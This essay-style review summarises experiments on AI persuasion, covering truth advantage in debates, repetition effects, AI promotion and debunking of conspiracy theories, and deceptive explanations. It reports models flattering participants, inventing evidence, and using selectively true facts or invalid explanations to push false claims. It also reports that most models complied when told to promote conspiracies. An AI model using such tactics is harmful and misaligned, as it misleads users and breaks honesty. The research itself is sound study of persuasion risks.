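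Each student in this experiment had an assistant that was either always right or always wrong in the early rounds, so trust, as well as the arguments, might have contributed to the gap. It was only 65% to 59% in the first conversation and grew later. Jones and colleagues doubt that trust explains the gap, because without feedback the assistant that had always been right did no better on the last question than the one that had always been wrong.

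Other research also suggests that reasons matter. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a surprising but correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A live exchange may not be necessary, though. The students in Paris read a single printed argument and could not reply to it, yet only the correct arguments changed their minds.

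It is less clear what makes the true arguments work. The AI used calculations and scientific principles more often when it argued for the truth, as we would expect if demonstration matters. But Jones and colleagues found no significant link between calculations and success after accounting for whether the answer was true. Flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to success. The AI's odds of winning were about 1.8 times as high when it complimented the participant's reasoning, although it may have given some of those compliments because the participant was already starting to agree.

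Human persuaders made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the correct answer, including the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. They were still more persuasive when they argued for the truth, so people can end up with the right answer without hearing a sound argument for it.

### Where the model gave in, and whether the subject matters

A truth advantage can also arise because the AI stops defending a false answer. The AI conceded most often on the sourdough puzzle, and second most often on a question about whether large or small nuts end up on top when someone shakes a mixed container. The large ones rise, and the AI sometimes conceded when it had to argue for the small ones. Before experiment 4, the researchers removed six questions with high concession rates, including these two, one about ice melting in a full bathtub, and one about whether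 a dropped bullet lands before a fired one.

The AI sometimes made these concessions without being forced to. About a fifth came in its first message, and in 14 of 119 cases it corrected someone who already agreed with the false answer. Concessions also became more common during the session, rising from 1.9% of first conversations to 13.3% of fifth ones when the AI had to argue for a falsehood. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less reliably as the text they process gets longer.

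The experiments show little about whether the truth advantage is larger for physics, probability, logic or factual questions. Jones and colleagues report the advantage for individual questions but don't test for differences between subjects, and four logic questions would be too few for a reliable comparison anyway. Most questions showed a truth advantage, but its size varied widely.

For a few questions, the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the false answer. One of these asks whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1. It does, and the proof takes only a few lines, but the AI persuaded people more easily that it does not. A proof helps only if listeners accept its steps, and many people feel strongly that the two numbers must differ by some tiny amount. The third of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions therefore fails here, even though the mathematics is settled.

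### What feedback changes

In some conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, so they could tell whether their adviser had been right. The table shows how often GPT-4.5 won the last conversation after arguing for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, or for the wrong answer in all four.

| Last question | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
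|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (experiments 1 and 2) | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, people became more sceptical of the adviser that kept being wrong, though it still won 61% of the time when they were unsure.

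Feedback can also make a falsehood more convincing. In experiment 1, an AI that had been right four times won 96% of its conversations when it argued for a false answer, compared with 71% for an AI that had been right only twice. Participants' accuracy rose from 50% to 58% on the first four questions, but on the last question it fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, so the earlier feedback had not helped them judge that question.

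People learned so little without feedback partly because advisers that were always right and advisers that were always wrong looked alike, except for the quality of their arguments. Jones and colleagues had every adviser agree with the participant on two early questions and disagree on two, always on questions where the participant felt sure. Participants resisted the false arguments more often, but they did not conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, people followed Claude less often after hearing it argue against an answer they were sure of. People there knew more of the answers, which may have made Claude's errors easier to recognise.

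Motivation may also matter. Liu and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, but Jones and colleagues did not. In the first three experiments, students who disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they answered more questions correctly on their own.

### Do better persuaders lose the advantage?

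Jones and colleagues suggest that the truth advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, because a strong persuader can make a good case for anything while a weak one needs the facts on its side. They base this partly on their comparison of GPT-5 with people. They also cite *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which found a smaller truth advantage for stronger persuaders in consultancy, where nobody argues back.

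Their own data only weakly support the idea. Any shrinkage in the truth's advantage is partly arithmetic, since a persuader that wins 96% of the time with falsehoods can gain at most 4 percentage points by arguing for the truth. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. In experiment 4, having the truth multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for human persuaders and 2.4 for GPT-5, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = .27).

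People also differ from GPT-5 in more than skill. When the human persuaders had to argue against the answer they had first chosen, they won 74% of the time if they were arguing for the truth and 26% if they were arguing for a falsehood. When they argued for their own answer, they won 56% and 43% of the time, respectively. So people may have done badly with falsehoods partly because they find deliberate lying difficult, but that cannot explain why they did so well when arguing for a correct answer they hadn't first chosen.

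Comparing the two AI models does not settle the question either, because GPT-5's truth advantage of 15 points falls within the range for GPT-4.5. In participants' first conversations with GPT-4.5, when they were confident and the AI had no track record, the advantage was 20 points in experiment 1, 34 in experiment 2 and 6 among the students without feedback in experiment 3.

The models' truth advantage has another possible explanation. Jones and colleagues note that a model may argue better for the answer it would give if nobody told it what to argue. On these questions, that answer is usually the true one. If this explains the advantage, it could disappear, or even reverse, on questions the model gets wrong. Human persuaders provide some evidence that truth itself helps, because they won about as often with a true answer they had first got wrong (57%) as with one they had got right (55%).

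One source of the truth advantage seems to be disappearing. Excluding the 12 conversations in which the AI gave in raised its success rate with falsehoods from 71% to 73% and reduced the overall truth advantage from 10 points to 8. GPT-5 never gave in. But excluding those conversations also made the effect of confidence slightly stronger. Most of the advantage therefore seems to depend on what the listener already knows, and a more persuasive AI would have to overcome that knowledge to eliminate the advantage.

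## Are popular misconceptions easier to argue than newly invented errors?

Popular misconceptions and invented errors differ most in what listeners already think about them. Someone who has often heard that vitamin C prevents colds may half believe it, but may also remember a doctor denying it. No one already believes or disputes the invented claim that Port Alba is the capital of Vanuatu. The evidence that misconceptions are easier to argue and the evidence that invented errors are easier come from separate fields.

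### What repetition does to belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read some statements while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes them with new statements.

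Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Repeating a claim raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, which they describe as a small effect. Their estimate includes a correction for small studies, which tended to report larger effects, perhaps because journals were less likely to publish null results.

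The effect can last for weeks. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) found it immediately after the first reading and after a day, a week and a month. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often people had seen them. This should favour popular misconceptions, which people hear over many years and from many sources.

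The usual explanation is fluency, meaning how easily people process a statement. Familiar statements are easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, because the two tend to go together in everyday life, but it misleads people when a false claim is familiar.

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only matters when people don't know the answer. The researchers also tested whether people search their memory first and rely on how easy a statement feels only if they find nothing. The answers fitted better with an account in which people can accept a statement that feels easy before they consult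 what they know. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result for a contested public issue.

### Does repetition help absurd claims?

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed people real fake-news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. A single exposure made a headline seem more accurate, both in the same session and a week later. This happened even when the story clashed with the reader's politics or was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. But repetition did not make statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square" seem more accurate. The researchers concluded that a claim needs only a little plausibility to benefit from repetition.

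Fazio and colleagues (2019) offered another interpretation, that repetition may raise belief in every statement by the same amount, but a true-or-false question can't detect the rise when nearly everyone is far from answering "true". Suppose people's impressions of a claim follow a bell curve, and repetition shifts the whole curve by a tenth of a standard deviation. This would raise a 50% acceptance rate to 54%, but a 0.6% rate to only 0.8%, a change that an ordinary experiment would miss.

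Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, used a finer scale and more repetition to look for a rise in belief that might otherwise be missed. They showed 232 Americans highly implausible statements, such as that elephants run faster than cheetahs. Each participant saw half of the statements five times before rating all of them from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). The average rating was −43.6 for new statements and −41.2 for repeated ones. Repetition therefore raised belief by only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people still rejected the claims. The effect varied, with 53% of participants rating the repeated statements as truer than the new ones and 28% rating them as less true.

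Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, challenge the idea that fluency comes before knowledge. They point out that Fazio and colleagues counted a falsehood as known if 60% of a separate group answered correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer. In their own experiment with 198 people, repetition increased belief in implausible falsehoods less than in plausible ones, and the answers better fitted an account in which people consult their memory first.

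This dispute is mostly about how the mind produces the effect. Under either explanation, repetition should noticeably increase belief in a misconception that people find fairly plausible, such as the one about vitamin C, but do little for one that most people dismiss, such as the claim that the Moon landings were staged.

Repetition also seems to matter less to people who are checking for errors. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports that participants who first rated headlines for interest later judged them more accurate than new headlines, but participants who first rated them for truthfulness did not. Someone who has to judge an AI's argument is already thinking about truth, so an AI may gain little by repeating an invented error during the conversation. But people usually pick up popular misconceptions when they have no particular reason to check them.

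Repetition can also make a claim seem more fake, according to *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*. Someone who has often heard that the Moon landings were a hoax has probably also often heard people ridicule the idea.

### Arguments the model has already read

Popular misconceptions also appear many times in language models' training text. A model that learns to predict what people write will learn some of their mistakes, which Lin, Hilton and Evans named "imitative falsehoods" when they released the TruthfulQA test in 2021. According to FutureAGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?*, the test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and the paranormal. Each question comes with lists of correct and incorrect answers. *CHORD* (2026), which uses the test to study false statements by models, notes that the answer people give most often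 may be the one the test is meant to catch.

Leading models now avoid most of these errors when simply asked a question. FutureAGI, which sells model evaluation tools, reported in May 2026 that they scored above 85% on one multiple-choice version of the test, so it no longer separates them well. Comparable scores are hard to find. LLM Stats' public ranking covers only 17 models, and an older Microsoft model leads it with 77.5%, perhaps because developers have lost interest in the test.

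A model that answers such questions correctly can still argue for the wrong answer when told to. It can argue that the Moon landings were a hoax by pointing out that the flag seems to wave and that the photographs show no stars. Both observations are accurate, and many people cannot explain them on the spot. But the model's training data also includes the explanations that a rod held the flag out and that the cameras' exposures were too short to capture stars. If a model argues less well for claims it can identify as false, one that improves on TruthfulQA could become slightly worse at defending popular misconceptions.

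Ready-made arguments probably help people more than they help an AI. A person defending Port Alba has to invent a history for it during a two-minute chat, whereas a model can produce one immediately, as Claude did with its story about Luther's monastery. For an AI, existing arguments may therefore help less by saving effort than by supplying real facts that hold up when checked.

### How far AIs can promote familiar conspiracy theories

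The most detailed evidence on familiar false claims comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They released three studies in January and added a fourth in July, when they retitled the paper *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. They then rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. In every study but the third, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated their belief again.

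The table shows the average change in belief, in points, for the models that mostly followed these instructions.

| Study | Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

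In the first two studies, the differences between promoting and debunking could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference to how readily GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory. The three newer models in the fourth study changed people's beliefs more, both when promoting and when debunking, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation.

These effects are much larger than the effect of repetition alone. Promotion in the first study raised belief by 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for repetition in the analysis by Ye and colleagues. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers had selected people with similar starting beliefs, and a smaller spread makes the same change larger in standard deviations. Even so, a misconception's familiarity seems likely to matter less than the quality of the case an AI makes for it, unless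 hearing a claim for years raises belief far more than a few repetitions in a laboratory.

The averages don't show how differently debunking and promotion changed belief. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 8% that far and more often produced small changes. Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded fewer people but led them to abandon the theory more completely. That would fit claims that have a decisive rebuttal the participant has not heard. Part of the difference may be due to where people started on the scale, though. Only someone who starts at 60 or below can rise 40 points, and only someone who starts at 40 or above can fall that far. If most people started slightly above the middle, more of them had room for a large fall.

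Results also varied by topic. In the first study, belief that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job rose by 19 points under promotion and fell by 26 under debunking. Belief in theories about COVID-19 rose by 21 points and fell by 18, and belief in theories about the Kennedy assassination moved by 14 in each direction. For election manipulation, promotion raised belief by 14 points, but debunking lowered it by only 6, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of these groups were small, with only 43 people for the 2001 attacks.

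Across all four studies, the gap between people who heard a theory promoted and people who heard it debunked was widest for the 2001 attacks (38.7 points) and narrowest for a cover-up at Area 51 (18.3 points), the American military base associated with UFO stories. The gap for the 2001 attacks may be wide because people have argued about them for 25 years, which gives a model plenty of material for either side. But the topics differ in many other ways, and different kinds of people may have chosen them.

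### Correction

After the AI promoted a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first study, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below where it started.

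This result also bears on invented errors. The theories were familiar, but the promoting AI was allowed to make up its evidence during the conversation, so nobody could have prepared a rebuttal to it. The correcting AI still succeeded, but it had considerable help. It could read the first AI's instructions and knew that the first AI had tried to mislead, and participants had just learned this too. An opponent who has to spot an invention without being told there is one has a harder task.

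### When the AI may use only accurate statements

In the third study, 818 people talked to GPT-4o under similar conditions, except that the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as effective at debunking them.

The fall had two causes. The model did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often argued against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, belief rose by between 7 and 8 points, which was 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o in the second study. These figures imply an average rise of about 4 points over all conversations, roughly a third of the 11.9 points in the second study. Costello and colleagues treat the results as exploratory because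 this study, unlike the other three, had no separate registered plan.

A rise of 7 or 8 points is substantial for an AI that is supposed to tell the truth. The researchers attribute it to arguments that use true facts selectively, and ratings from an automated fact-checker support this explanation. In each of the first three studies, among conversations where the AI promoted a false claim, the quarter with the most accurate statements still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively.

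The clearest advantage of a familiar conspiracy theory over an invented error may be that an AI can argue for it without saying anything false. Believers have spent decades finding real coincidences, secrets and official lies that the AI can cite. Nobody has gathered such material for the claim that Vanuatu's capital is Port Alba. An AI limited to true statements could say that many ports have Spanish names, or that few people can name Vanuatu's capital, but neither fact would make the claim much more convincing. A rule against false statements should therefore weaken arguments for invented errors more than arguments for familiar ones, although nobody seems to have tested this.

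### A model that mostly refused

In the fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models that had their normal safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

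When the models were told to promote a theory, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's supporting claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. Among the three compliant models, those with a smaller share of false claims raised belief more, with Claude raising it most and Gemini least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the idea that there are plenty of true claims to use in support of a familiar theory.

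GPT-5.2's behaviour means that which falsehoods an AI argues most easily depends partly on what its developer has trained it to refuse. Developers can anticipate well-known conspiracy theories and health myths but not errors that nobody has invented yet, so a model might defend a harmless-looking new error more readily than a well-known myth. The study tested only conspiracy theories, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

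### What people chose to share

Participants in the fourth study also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to publish it. Debunking reduced the share of people likely to publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share likely to publish one against it by 22.2 points.

Promotion had much less effect on what people would post. The share of people likely to publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted people's posts about three times as much as promotion did, even though the two shifted private belief about equally. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing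 something that may be false because it could damage their reputation.

If people behave the same way with invented errors, an AI could convince many people of one without making it a popular misconception, because people would also have to repeat it. But these posts were imaginary, and a claim may spread widely even if only a small share of people are willing to publish it.

### What favours an invented error

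The main advantage of an invented error is that nobody has prepared a reply. Someone who has seen a television programme about the Moon-landing hoax may remember why the flag seemed to wave, but a listener who hears a made-up story about Port Alba, a fictional capital of Vanuatu, can only judge how likely it sounds. Fact-checkers have not written about the story, and a model's training text contains no ready rebuttal. The model may still be able to state that the capital is Port Vila, which is a complete rebuttal for anyone who trusts the speaker.

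Novelty may also make an argument more impressive. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, people rated how much new information the AI gave them on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.15 when the AI promoted a conspiracy theory and 5.14 when it debunked one. People also rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84. The second study found similar differences. The researchers suggest that a case for a conspiracy theory may seem more informative because it violates expectations.

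However, these ratings are of new arguments for an old claim, so they don't show that people prefer new claims. They may also reflect agreeableness, since the promoting AI supported a theory that participants already found partly credible, while the debunking AI challenged it. The ratings were inconsistent across the project, too. When the researchers pooled conversations from all four studies in which the models complied, a combined score for strength, new information, collaboration and impartiality favoured the debunking AI by 0.23 standard deviations.

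Other research suggests that people distrust new claims that conflict with what they have heard. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that seeing a statement made people less likely to believe a similarly worded one with a different meaning. People who have heard of Port Vila should therefore be less likely to accept Port Alba than people who haven't. An invented error avoids this problem if listeners know nothing about the subject.

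Readers may also take strangeness as a warning. *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news* describes research by Pennycook and Rand in which people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were better at telling false news from real news. The pattern depended on how plausible the headlines were, which suggests that these people treat extreme implausibility as a sign that a story is fake.

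An invented error can quickly become somewhat familiar. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports an experiment in which people saw made-up headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. People who had seen the anti-vaccine headlines once rated their accuracy at 2.18 on average, while those who had seen them several times rated it at 2.56. Repetition had no clear effect on ratings of false pro-vaccine headlines, and people's intentions to get vaccinated did not change in either case.

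### How much the starting point matters

Low initial belief is the main obstacle for an invented error. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, belief started near 50 and rose by 13.7 points. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the AI's case multiplied the odds by about 1.8. An equally strong case for an invented claim that starts at 10% would raise belief only to about 17%.

But an invented claim can start above 10%. People who know nothing about Vanuatu may find Port Alba about as likely as Port Vila, and an AI that can choose what to invent can pick something equally plausible. It can't do this with a popular misconception, which may have lost most of its plausibility through years of public rebuttal. Liu and colleagues' published averages combine made-up answers with ordinary trivia, so they do not show how easily people accept a plausible invention.

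The experiments by Costello and colleagues cannot show this either. Participants chose theories they had already heard of and half believed, so the studies contain no invented claims. A direct test would have the same AI argue for both well-known and newly invented conspiracy theories that people found equally plausible beforehand. If belief in both rose equally, popular misconceptions would be easier to argue mainly because people already find them more plausible. If belief in the familiar theories still rose more, the likely reason would be that the AI can draw on existing arguments for them. Repeating the test with an AI limited to accurate statements would show how much of those arguments consists of true but misleading facts.

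## How much does it matter whether a claim can be checked?

When Costello and colleagues told an AI to use only accurate statements, it became worse at promoting conspiracy theories but still raised belief in them. A listener who looked up each statement might have found nothing wrong, so checking protects people from only some false arguments. It also helps only when someone in the conversation can check the claim and does so.

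### Claims that nobody present can check

An uncheckable claim is safe from refutation, but that alone gives listeners no reason to believe it. The stranger who swears that a second-hand phone has never been dropped would probably swear the same thing if it had been. If 95% of sellers with undropped phones say this, and 80% of sellers with dropped ones do too, then sellers with undropped phones are only about 1.2 times as likely to say it (95/80). By Bayes' rule, a buyer who was 70% confident that the phone had never been dropped should become only 73% confident.

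Now suppose the seller offers to let any repair shop open the phone. If 90% of sellers with undropped phones would make this offer, but only 20% of sellers with dropped phones would, the offer has a strength of 4.5. It should raise the buyer's confidence from 70% to 91%, even if the buyer never visits a repair shop. The offer is convincing because a dishonest seller would risk exposure by making it.

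Checkable claims gain some credibility, whether or not anyone checks them, because a person who makes a false one risks being caught. An AI persuader loses nothing if it is caught, so listeners give its precise dates and statistics too much weight if they treat them as they would a person's.

Some people hold a claim in a way that lets no possible evidence count against it. If documents about a secret plot turn up, they take them as proof, and if none turn up, they conclude that the plotters destroyed them. This violates probability theory, because a consistent reasoner can't let some evidence strengthen a claim unless other possible evidence would weaken it. A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose someone is 40% confident in the plot, thinks there is a 10% chance of finding documents,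 and would become 60% confident on finding them. Finding nothing then has to lower their confidence to about 38%. If finding nothing would leave it at 40%, finding documents can't raise it either.

Real believers may count the documents as evidence if they exist and excuse their absence if they don't. People may also find it easier to keep a belief they already value when nobody can refute it. But that would help an uncheckable claim keep its believers, which is different from persuading people who doubt it.

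The forecasts in Liu and colleagues' quiz fit this distinction, because compliance was high but the shift from baseline was no larger than for factual questions. Forecasts are only a mild example of hard-to-check claims, because events settle them within weeks. No experiment with an AI persuader seems to have tested claims that can never be settled, such as those about a dead politician's private motives, against checkable claims that people found equally plausible at the start.

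An AI can use checkable facts to support a conclusion that can't itself be checked. For example, nobody can look up whether Britain should raise a particular tax, but an AI can cite figures on revenue, wages and other countries' experience. The largest study of AI persuasion so far tested conclusions of this kind.

### More facts, more persuasion, less accuracy

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

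The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight approaches. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, more than any other approach. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out people's experiences and listens without judging them.

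The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and found 466,769. Across the eight approaches, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. The researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims by itself, so something else about conversations with many claims could account for part of the association.

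Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an AI with access to web search whose ratings largely agreed with those of human fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
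| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 (open models) | −2.2 |
| Training the model on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to invent information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such an AI would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied. In a conversation of the usual nine minutes, the listener would hear a new checkable claim every 24 seconds, which leaves no time to look them up.

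### Do the false claims help?

These results could mean that false claims are more persuasive than true ones, or that a model makes more mistakes when it produces more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use invented information did not make it more persuasive. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

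The test with invented information was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers were comparing two versions of the model that were almost equally accurate, so they could have missed even a strong effect of false claims.

It also matters that the political positions were opinions, because a model can find plenty of true facts to support either side of most policy debates. If listeners don't check, a real statistic and an invented one of the same size should persuade them about equally, so a model with enough real statistics gains little by inventing more. A false factual conclusion usually has less true evidence in its favour. That may be why the accuracy instruction in Costello and colleagues' third study reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about a third, even in conversations where the AI did argue for the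 conspiracy theory.

A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. The rest may have disappeared because some participants had looked up what the model told them during that month, or because they had forgotten it.

### What happens when checking takes one click

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested what happens when people can check a chatbot's false claims. McVerry (2026) describes their experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list, received false information in reply, and rated how credible the assistant was.

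Participants who got a more conversational assistant found its false information more credible than other participants did, even when the information was as far-fetched as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. A conversational manner adds no evidence for a claim, so the difference came from presentation alone.

Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check the assistant's reply. Some had no way to check it, and some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that would check the reply against evidence. Some of them could ignore the button, and the rest had to click it before continuing. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked the button.

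When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. We probably can't expect a much higher rate, since the button was beside the reply and the participants believed they were there to test the assistant. People using an ordinary chatbot usually have to search for themselves and decide which source to believe. The participants who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may not fully explain their lower trust.

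### What an explanation adds, and when people see through it

An AI can also defend a checkable falsehood by giving a reason for it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much more an assertion changes people's beliefs when it comes with a reason. They asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline as true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, that began "This is true because" or "This is false because".

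A wrong label from the AI, without an explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. So about 70% of the combined effect came from the label alone, which participants could have checked but had been given no reason to believe. Explanations might matter more today, because current models write much better ones than GPT-3 did.

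Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may not contradict the truth advantage that Jones and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant, while Danry and colleagues measured how far ratings moved in either direction. If participants already leaned towards the right answer, an honest explanation mostly repeated what they thought and could not move their ratings far, while a deceptive one contradicted them and could move their ratings further. Danry and colleagues had not planned to compare deceptive and honest explanations in this way, and they suggest a different reason for the result, that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional.

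The most useful result concerns explanations that don't support their conclusion. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. Suppose an AI labels a headline about a city banning bicycles as true because many cyclists there ignore red lights. The statement about cyclists may well be correct, but the city could still allow bicycles. A reader can spot this flaw without looking anything up.

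Danry and colleagues found evidence that some readers notice bad logic when it supports a false headline, but not when it attacks a true one. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline less if the explanation was logically invalid, by an estimated 0.35 points. When the AI called a true headline false, readers who noticed the flaw should have believed the headline more. Belief was instead 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations, though this difference could be due to chance.

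People who thought they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more when the AI gave a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their ability to judge the explanation. Participants' scores on a short test of whether they resist tempting wrong answers made no clear difference.

### Arguments in which every statement is true

A selectively true argument leaves the listener to draw the false conclusion. In early 2021, a *Chicago Tribune* headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after COVID-19 vaccination and that the CDC was investigating why. The headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But among a million adults, several hundred die in any two weeks, so after mass vaccination some deaths will follow a dose by coincidence. We would expect such stories whether or not the vaccine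 was dangerous, which makes any one of them weak evidence that it was.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much such stories affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intentions, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) puts the total number of participants at 18,725. The researchers then used ratings by other people and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and combined these predictions with the number of views.

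The more strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful, the more it lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated. This held whether or not the headline was true, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered intentions more per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, 0.3% of the total, while the story about the doctor received 54.9 million. The researchers estimated that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much.

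These figures also give a rough estimate of how persuasive each view of an unflagged story was. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so the flagged stories' 8.7 million views amount to about one for every 27 users. If the effects of separate views add up, each view of a flagged story lowered intentions by about 1.3 points. CIDRAP reports that the unflagged stories received hundreds of millions of views. Even if the number was close to a billion, each view would have lowered intentions by about half a point. On this estimate, a view of an unflagged story had at least 40% of the effect of a view of a flagged one.

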